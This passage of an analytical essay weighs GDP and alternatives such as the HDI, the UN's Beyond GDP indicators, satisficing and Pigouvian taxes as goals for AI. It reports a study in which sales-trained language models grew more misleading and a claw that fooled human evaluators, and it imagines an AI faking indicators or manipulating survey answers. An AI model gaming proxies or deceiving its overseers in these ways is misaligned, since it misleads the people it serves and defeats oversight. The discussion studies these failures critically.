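False figures break the link between reported GDP and actual output, but Hendrycks's argument depends more on the link between output and wellbeing. *Pollution for Promotion* (Jia, 2013) provides better evidence on that link. Jia studied the governors of 30 Chinese provinces from 1993 to 2010. The Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, decides on governors' promotions, and Jia counted a governor as connected if a former colleague had joined it. Growth improved connected governors'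 chances of promotion more than it improved other governors' chances, so gaining a connection strengthened the incentive to pursue growth. The Committee's membership changed for reasons that probably had little to do with a given governor's province, so Jia could compare the same governor with and without a connection.

Gaining a connection raised industrial water pollution by about 12%. Pollution per unit of GDP rose by about 9%, so higher output alone does not explain the increase. Sulphur dioxide emissions rose by 8%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rely on. Jia also found that droughts, which make hydroelectric power scarce, usually raised the use of coal-fired power by about 4%, but by about 9% under a connected governor.

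These results depend on a small number of governors whose connections changed. Powerful friends might also have protected governors from punishment or sent them extra money. Jia found no sign of protection and argues that money from the centre cannot explain all the results. The version published twelve years later, *Pollution for promotion* (Jia, 2025), confirmed the rise in pollution with satellite data.

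The study shows that a stronger reward for growth led officials to sacrifice something the reward left out. It doesn't prove that people in those provinces were worse off overall. The same incentives encouraged growth, and Jia suggests that this may help to explain how China grew so fast despite the importance of connections. In terms of the earlier example, China may still have been below 8 hours, where more output is worth what is given up for it.

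The Party has since tried to change how it rewards local officials. In December 2013 its Organization Department ruled that regional GDP and its growth should not be the only main measures of their work, and banned rankings based on them (Xinhua, *China shifts away from GRP-obsessed assessments*, 2013). The department told Xinhua (2013) that this did not mean "we no longer want GDP or economic growth". Guizhou province cut the weight of GDP in its evaluations of cities and counties from 20% to 12–14% (Li Jun and Jia Tingting, *GDP to play smaller role in comprehensive evaluations*, 2013).

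The new rules seem to have worked only in part. *Greening the career incentive structure for local officials in China* (2021) found that cutting pollution improved the promotion prospects of county leaders, but found no such link for the party secretaries of prefectures and provinces. *When Growth Stumbles, Pollute?* (Du and Li, 2023) found that during the trade war with the United States, a 1% increase in a city's tariff burden raised sulphur dioxide by 0.9% and fine particles by 0.7%. This is consistent with officials relaxing environmental enforcement to protect growth, though firms that were losing money might also have spent less on controlling their emissions.

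In 2026 the Party ran another campaign, this time against views of good performance that lead to vanity projects and hidden risks. As it began, Tang Dajie, a think-tank researcher, told the South China Morning Post that Beijing had not explained how it would appraise growth differently. In June, *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?* (Wei, 2026) described new cases of falsification. In August, Xinhua's *Xi stresses consolidating, expanding campaign on correct view of governance performance* (2026) reported that the campaign had basically concluded and that Xi Jinping had called for better systems of assessment. A government can revise a target that people are gaming, but China's government was still working on its revision thirteen years later.

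### AI trained to win customers

Commercial AI is under pressure to win sales and attention rather than to raise GDP. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what such pressure does to language models. El and Zou had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another language model played an audience of 20 characters, who chose the message they preferred from each pair on the same subject. El and Zou then trained each model to write more like the winners and, in one version, also to predict the audience's reasons. They did not reward dishonesty, and they instructed the models to stay truthful.

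The table gives the results for the version that used the audience's reasons. The win rate is against the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
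| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The models became more misleading in five of the six cases. Qwen's disinformation on social media almost tripled, although more than 95% of its posts still passed the check. El and Zou argue that competitive success brings more deception, but the table supports this only loosely. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers, and Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate.

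The gains in persuasiveness extended from the simulated audience to real people. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions by Llama, and the participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The experiment is good evidence that training on a commercial measure can make a model less honest without anyone intending it. It does not measure how often this happens in larger models, whose developers also train them to be honest.

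### Whether growth protects the people who produce it

Defenders of growth can object that an AI with any foresight would not work people to exhaustion. Lasting growth needs healthy, educated workers, so an AI trying to maximise GDP over decades would build hospitals and schools. This is a good objection, because the theorem ignores how health and education raise output.

If the objection is right, the damage is smaller but doesn't disappear. Suppose that output equals hours worked only up to 12 hours a day, and falls after that because the worker is too tired. An AI maximising output would have the worker stop at 12 hours. The worker would avoid the misery of a 15-hour day, but their wellbeing would be 3.87 when it could have been 4.16. An AI that values health only for its effect on output will protect health only as far as output requires. It would have little reason to care for people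 too old to work.

AI might also weaken the protection itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people's labour. Workers spend their wages, so companies make what workers want. Workers can also strike, and governments funded by taxes on citizens' labour have reason to keep those citizens productive and content. If AI became a better substitute for people in nearly all work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and each of these mechanisms would weaken. In the example, output would no longer fall when the worker was tired, because it would no longer depend on the worker.

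GDP could keep rising throughout. It includes investment as well as household spending, so building data centres for AI companies adds to it even if households buy nothing more. Kulveit and colleagues describe two scenarios. In the milder one, people stay well off through investments or government payments but lose influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks rich.

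Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes the feedback that makes things worse but omits the feedback that might stop it. People organise against changes that threaten them, and may do so in anticipation, before the technology arrives. Jedlička is right that a society is unlikely to become powerless without resisting. But strikes work because employers need workers, so resistance would have a better chance before AI had replaced most of them. Kulveit and colleagues also assume that AI will outperform people across almost all cognitive work. If many jobs still need people, growth will still depend on them.

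Employees' share of American national income has fallen since about 1970, but that doesn't show that this process has begun. Most of the decline came before companies could use language models, and economists have blamed globalisation, weaker unions and the market power of large firms. AI could also lower the share without replacing anyone, if the boom in building data centres raised the profits of chip companies. Nor does a smaller share have to mean lower pay. If the share fell from 50% to 49%, total pay would still rise as long as total income grew by more than about 2%. The size of the decline also depends on how economists measure it. Kulveit and colleagues, who use a different measure, write that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

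### Whether a market is an optimiser

A regulated market is also very different from a single AI with a single goal. Firms want different things, customers can go elsewhere, and governments change the rules when something goes wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give this objection some support. They proved that a robot with an incomplete objective can keep making people better off if someone regularly revises the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources or interfere with the revisions, and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

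Even a crude rule can help a great deal. If the law limited work to 10 hours a day, an AI that maximised output would leave the worker with a wellbeing of 4.09, close to the best possible 4.16. The theorem's disastrous conclusion requires omitted attributes to fall very far, and laws on safety, pollution and working hours exist partly to prevent that.

But a market can apply a lot of optimisation pressure without a central optimiser. If business goes to whoever has the fewest scruples, as Korinek warned, competition can push many firms towards the same kind of gaming even if none would have chosen it. AI could increase that pressure by finding profitable tricks faster than people. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies enriched by AI could use their money to influence the rules, which would interfere with the revisions the proof depends on. Regulation can keep a market well short of the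 thought experiment, but only if regulators notice the harm and change the rules before firms find a way round them.

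## Other goals and whether they avoid the problem

Hendrycks suggests that AI systems may need to consider several things, such as equality, sustainability and personal fulfilment. He notes that economists generally judge a country's wellbeing by a "report card" of indicators, and he offers the Human Development Index (HDI) as a measure that is closer than GDP to what people value. He doesn't claim that either would be a safe goal for an AI, and his account of proxy gaming gives reasons to doubt it.

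### The Human Development Index

The HDI adds life expectancy and schooling to income. The United Nations Development Programme, which publishes it, sets out the method in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025). Each ingredient becomes a score between 0 and 1:

health = (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20)

education = ½ × (expected years of schooling / 18 + mean years of schooling / 15)

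income = (ln *y* − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Here *y* is gross national income per person, which is close to GDP per person. Expected years of schooling are the years a child starting school now can expect, and mean years are the years the average adult has had. In 2023 Benin had a life expectancy of 60.8 years, 10.4 expected and 3.2 mean years of schooling, and an income of $3,806 per person. Its scores for life expectancy, schooling and income were 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550, which give an HDI of 0.515.

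The HDI has real advantages over GDP as a goal. Because of the logarithm, extra money counts for less in richer countries. Another $1,000 per person would raise Benin's income score from 0.550 to 0.585, but that of a country with $60,000 per person only from 0.966 to 0.969. Above $75,000 it would add nothing, and nine countries, including Norway and Singapore, had passed that level in 2023. An AI told to maximise the HDI would therefore have no direct reason to pursue income beyond the cap. It also couldn't use money to make up for a collapse in health, because the formula multiplies the scores together.

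But the HDI counts years of schooling, whether or not the pupils learn anything. If Benin kept its children in classrooms for four more years, its HDI would rise from 0.515 to 0.559, moving it from UNDP's "low" category to "medium". For income alone to produce the same rise, it would have to nearly triple. An AI maximising HDI would find it much easier to fill classrooms than to make the country richer, and it would have no reason to hire good teachers.

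### The United Nations proposal

A newer list of indicators closes that loophole because it measures education partly by the share of young people who reach a minimum standard in reading and mathematics. The list comes from *Counting What Counts*, a report published on 7 May 2026 by the United Nations (UN) High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP. UN member states asked in 2024 for a limited set of indicators to go alongside GDP, and the Secretary-General appointed the group's 14 experts to propose one.

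The report proposes 31 indicators, nearly half of them from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Five cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet, which the group calls foundational principles. Another 14 describe current wellbeing, including disposable income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness and air pollution. Six measure equity and inclusion, including the richest 1%'s share of wealth. The last six cover sustainability, meaning whether a country is preserving the equipment, skills, trust, institutions and natural resources that future wellbeing depends on.

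The group says these indicators complement GDP. It says growth helps pay for health systems and schools, and so indirectly helps people live longer. Kaushik Basu, who co-chaired the group, said in the UN's *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026) that moving beyond GDP "does not mean eschewing economic growth". The group agrees with Hendrycks about AI, and calls it "myopic" to judge the technology's merit by its contribution to GDP alone.

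Governments broadly welcomed the report but worried about missing data and the cost of collecting it. The UN (2026) announced on 10 November that talks were resuming under Spain and Malaysia to negotiate a General Assembly resolution. Some governments want no headline number, some want a few, and others want a single index. The experts had failed to agree on one, which disappointed some people, according to a report on a July meeting by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD (2026)).

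### One number or many

The disagreement is hard to settle because a single index contains value judgements that its readers rarely see. The HDI, for example, implicitly prices a year of life. If life expectancy in Benin fell by one year, an extra $360 of annual income per person would restore the country's HDI score. In a country with a life expectancy of 82 and an income of $60,000, offsetting the same loss would take about $6,600. The formula thus values a year of life in the rich country about 18 times as highly, though few people would openly defend that. The expert group calls the HDI's equal weights transparent but "essentially arbitrary".

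A set of separate indicators avoids such prices by leaving someone else to weigh the indicators against each other. That suits a parliament, whose job is to argue about priorities, but it gives an AI incomplete instructions. If one plan would reduce homicides and another would reduce loneliness, the 31 indicators do not determine which is better. Unless the government or the developer decides, the AI's training will in effect determine the choice.

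The group sketched a compromise that would start with household income, adjust it for inequality, and lower it further where health or the environment fell short of a benchmark. The weights would come from evidence about people's preferences, much as in Jones and Klenow's welfare measure. This would make the value judgements explicit, but the group admits that many of the indicators do not yet have estimated weights.

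### Why more indicators help only so far

Even with perfect weights, the indicators would be proxies. Hendrycks describes three defects that make proxies vulnerable to gaming: structural errors, limits to supervision and lack of adaptivity.

A structural error is the omission of something that matters. YouTube used to recommend videos according to how long people watched them, so some creators used misleading titles and increasingly extreme material to hold viewers' attention. The company responded by using a wider range of measures. Adding indicators is the right remedy, but never a complete one. The UN list has no indicator of free elections or free speech, and the experts concede that numbers cannot meaningfully capture torture or forced disappearances. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes can apply even if only one is missing.

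Structural errors also arise when an organisation divides a goal into parts. Hendrycks imagines a company that judges its sales staff by the number of calls they make, which leads them to make many short, useless calls. A government would probably divide the 31 indicators among its ministries in the same way. One indicator is the share of rural people who live within two kilometres of an all-season road. A transport ministry could raise this share by building roads that pass every village but don't connect them to anywhere useful.

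Supervision is limited by what an overseer can see. Researchers trained a simulated robot claw to grasp a ball, using people's judgements of video clips, and the claw learned to hover in front of the ball so that it appeared to be holding it. Several of the UN indicators are survey answers, such as whether people feel safe walking alone after dark, and an AI might find it easier to change people's answers than to make the streets safer. Data for several indicators also arrive two to four years late. A long list of indicators helps because separate measures can expose each other's errors, as electricity use and rail freight did for China's GDP. Faking 31 consistent numbers is harder than faking one, but a capable AI might manage it.

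A proxy lacks adaptivity if it stays the same while the people or machines pursuing it learn. The UN experts want a standing group to revise the indicators. But revision can lead to what Hendrycks calls proxy inflation. If schools teach to the test, scores rise without better learning, and examiners have to keep raising the standard. Schools could inflate the UN's indicator of reading and mathematics in the same way. An AI that found loopholes within days could use them for a long time before an international committee agreed on a revision.

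### Aiming for enough

The defects Hendrycks describes do the most damage when an AI pushes a measure to its limit, so another approach is to ask for enough of several things instead of as much as possible of one. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose this in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They belong to the post-growth movement, which opposes pursuing GDP growth in rich countries. They argue that AI is unlikely to serve human wellbeing if the economy that produces it does not, and call this the economic alignment problem.

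Their alternative is satisficing, which they define as meeting several thresholds at once, with none substituting for another, and without pursuing any single objective to an extreme. The thresholds come from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut". Its inner ring marks the least people need in areas such as health and education, and its outer ring marks the most pressure the planet can safely bear. The AI's task would be to bring humanity into the space between the rings.

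Suppose an AI must keep the output of the overworked person from the previous section at 6 or more and their free time at 6 hours or more. Any working day of 6 to 10 hours would meet both requirements and leave the person's wellbeing close to its maximum.

This works because both thresholds are within reach and cover everything that matters to the person. But the real world starts outside the Doughnut. O'Neill and colleagues themselves report that humanity is exceeding seven of nine planetary boundaries while billions of people cannot meet their essential needs. An AI that could not fix everything at once would have to decide which shortfall to reduce first, which brings back the problem of weights. It might also neglect anything without a threshold. And if it tried to maximise the chance of meeting every threshold, it could keep acquiring resources for ever smaller gains in certainty.

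O'Neill and colleagues say it is harder to imagine a catastrophe from an AI with this task than from one told to maximise GDP. The claim is plausible, but they argue for it without testing it. They also exaggerate when they say developing advanced AI in a growth-oriented economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. Companies train AI to be useful to paying customers, which can do harm in other ways.

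The case against growth is also much weaker for poor countries. Benin's income is about $10 per person per day, so even dividing it equally would leave everyone poor. O'Neill and colleagues criticise growth only in wealthy nations, but they also propose caps on energy and material use. Global caps would have to leave room for countries like Benin to build the power stations, clinics and homes that richer countries already have.

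### Maximising a broader kind of wealth

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks rich countries should pursue growth too. His book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) defends commitments to sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights. *The Case for the Longer Term*, his essay summarising the book, begins with the problem that most policies help some people and harm others, and there is no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. But he thinks a much richer society is better for virtually everyone in it. Almost anyone would prefer Denmark today to Denmark in 1930. So a policy that makes a society much richer in the long run avoids most of the difficulty of comparing winners with losers.

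Cowen's argument relies heavily on compound growth. If the American economy had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been about as rich as Mexicans. With two extra points of growth a year, a country's income after 55.5 years would be triple what it would otherwise have been. Cowen also argues that people's wellbeing matters no less because they live in the future. Someone who opposes growth for the sake of present wellbeing therefore has to justify the loss to many later generations.

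Cowen wants a broader measure than GDP, one that includes environmental sustainability and leisure. Comment's *The Elusive Common Good* notes that he also includes household work and, later in the book, health. Unlimited overwork or pollution would therefore not count as success. Cowen accepts that governments should protect the environment and provide other public goods, but he opposes redistribution when it slows growth. Joshua Kim, a sociologist who replied to the essay, accepted the arithmetic but asked why today's poor should give up help for the sake of grandchildren who will be richer anyway. Cowen's best answer is that slower growth would also harm the poor of the future, though this answer is weaker where redistribution slows growth only slightly.

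Cowen's proposal would be a better goal for an AI than GDP because it includes more of what people value and its absolute rights would forbid some of the worst shortcuts. But according to the review in Comment, his measure keeps changing as he adds to it, and Cowen says he did not try to set out the scope of the rights. An AI would need both the measure and the rights defined in detail. Cowen also takes comfort in his view that maximising growth requires little more than ordinary morality, such as working hard, saving and being loyal to family and friends. That may be true while growth depends on people, but an AI that could produce growth without them would have less need for it.

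### Correcting prices

Many economists would keep markets and change prices so that companies pay for the harm they do, rather than give the economy a single goal. A tax equal to the harm an activity does to outsiders is called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou. Suppose a data centre can run two jobs, one with a profit of $100 and the other $20, and each does $30 of damage through its emissions. With a tax of $30 per job, the company would keep the first and drop the second, and nobody would need to define wellbeing for the whole of society. O'Neill and colleagues also recommend such taxes, so the remedy has support among both defenders and critics of growth.

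A tax on harm covers only the harm that is measured. A company that maximises profit, especially with AI's help, will look for harms that the tax authority has missed. Correcting prices with a tax also leaves the distribution of income largely as it was, so richer people's preferences would still count for more.

Legal liability does a similar job for accidents, but bankruptcy limits it. One way round this is to charge for the risk in advance. The company at the start of the report could double its value from $100 million to $200 million, with a 0.1% chance of an accident. If the accident would do $1 trillion of damage, the charge for the expected damage would be 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion. That is ten times the possible gain, so the company would abandon the project. Compulsory insurance could have the same effect. Either way, somebody has to estimate the probability of an accident,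 which the company has an incentive to understate, and put a price on the worst case, human extinction.

### Weighing growth against extinction

Charles Jones, who devised the welfare measure with Klenow, studied that case in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper, 2023; published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma*, 2024). He asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for the growth AI might bring.

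In his simplest model, using AI for *T* years multiplies consumption per person by e^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*). He sets growth, *g*, at 10% a year and, purely for illustration, the extinction risk, *δ*, at 1% a year. The aim is to choose *T* to maximise expected welfare,

e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*), where *c* = e^(*gT*),

with today's consumption set at 1 and the value of being dead set at 0. A little more use of AI brings a risk *δ* of losing *u*(*c*) and a gain of *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little more consumption. It is best to stop when these are equal, which happens when

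*u*(*c*) / [*c* × *u*′(*c*)] = *g*/*δ* = 10.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For Americans today it is about 6, because they value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year.

How much further AI should go depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, *u* and the left side both equal 6 + ln *c*. The left side reaches 10 when ln *c* = 4, so consumption should rise 55-fold. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If the curve flattens more sharply, with *u* = 7 − 1/*c*, the left side is 7*c* − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

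The difference arises because the curve that flattens more sharply has a ceiling, while the logarithm has none. On the sharper curve, life today is worth 6 and even infinite wealth could not raise it above 7, so extinction would destroy six times as much as the greatest possible gain. In a fuller version of the model, where the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, Jones calculated the largest one-off risk worth taking for an AI that immediately made consumption infinite. The parameter *γ* measures how sharply utility flattens.

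| Utility curve | Best rise in consumption (simple model) | Extinction risk accepted (simple model) | Largest risk for infinite consumption | The same, if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (*γ* = 1) | 55-fold | 33% | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| Sharper (*γ* = 2) | 1.57-fold | 4% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Sharper still (*γ* = 3) | 1.27-fold | 2% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

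The last column is much higher for the sharper curves because longer lives, unlike extra consumption, do not run into the ceiling.

A planner who cared only about expected output would never stop using the AI. Expected output is e^(−*δT*) × e^(*gT*), which grows by 9% for every further year of use, so the larger economy would always outweigh the lower chance of survival, even as that chance fell towards zero. A planner who cared about expected welfare instead would have a reason to stop, even on the logarithmic curve. If the extinction risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, it would be best for that planner not to use the AI at all on any of the three curves.

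Giving more weight to the future, as Cowen recommends, can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. When Jones did so with *γ* = 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%, because many more generations would enjoy the longer lives. Jones leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, and he treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, whereas many people think extinction is worse. Both choices probably make his acceptable risks too high.

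Within the model, poorer people should be more willing to gamble, since extra consumption is worth more to them. A single limit on risk would therefore suit some people much better than others. Jones finds what the logarithm implies about infinite consumption unappealing, and economists often use more sharply curved utility functions, but choosing a curve is still partly a value judgement. Anyone who told an AI to maximise welfare would have to choose one, and changing *γ* from 2 to 1 would raise the extinction risk the AI accepted from 4% to 33%.
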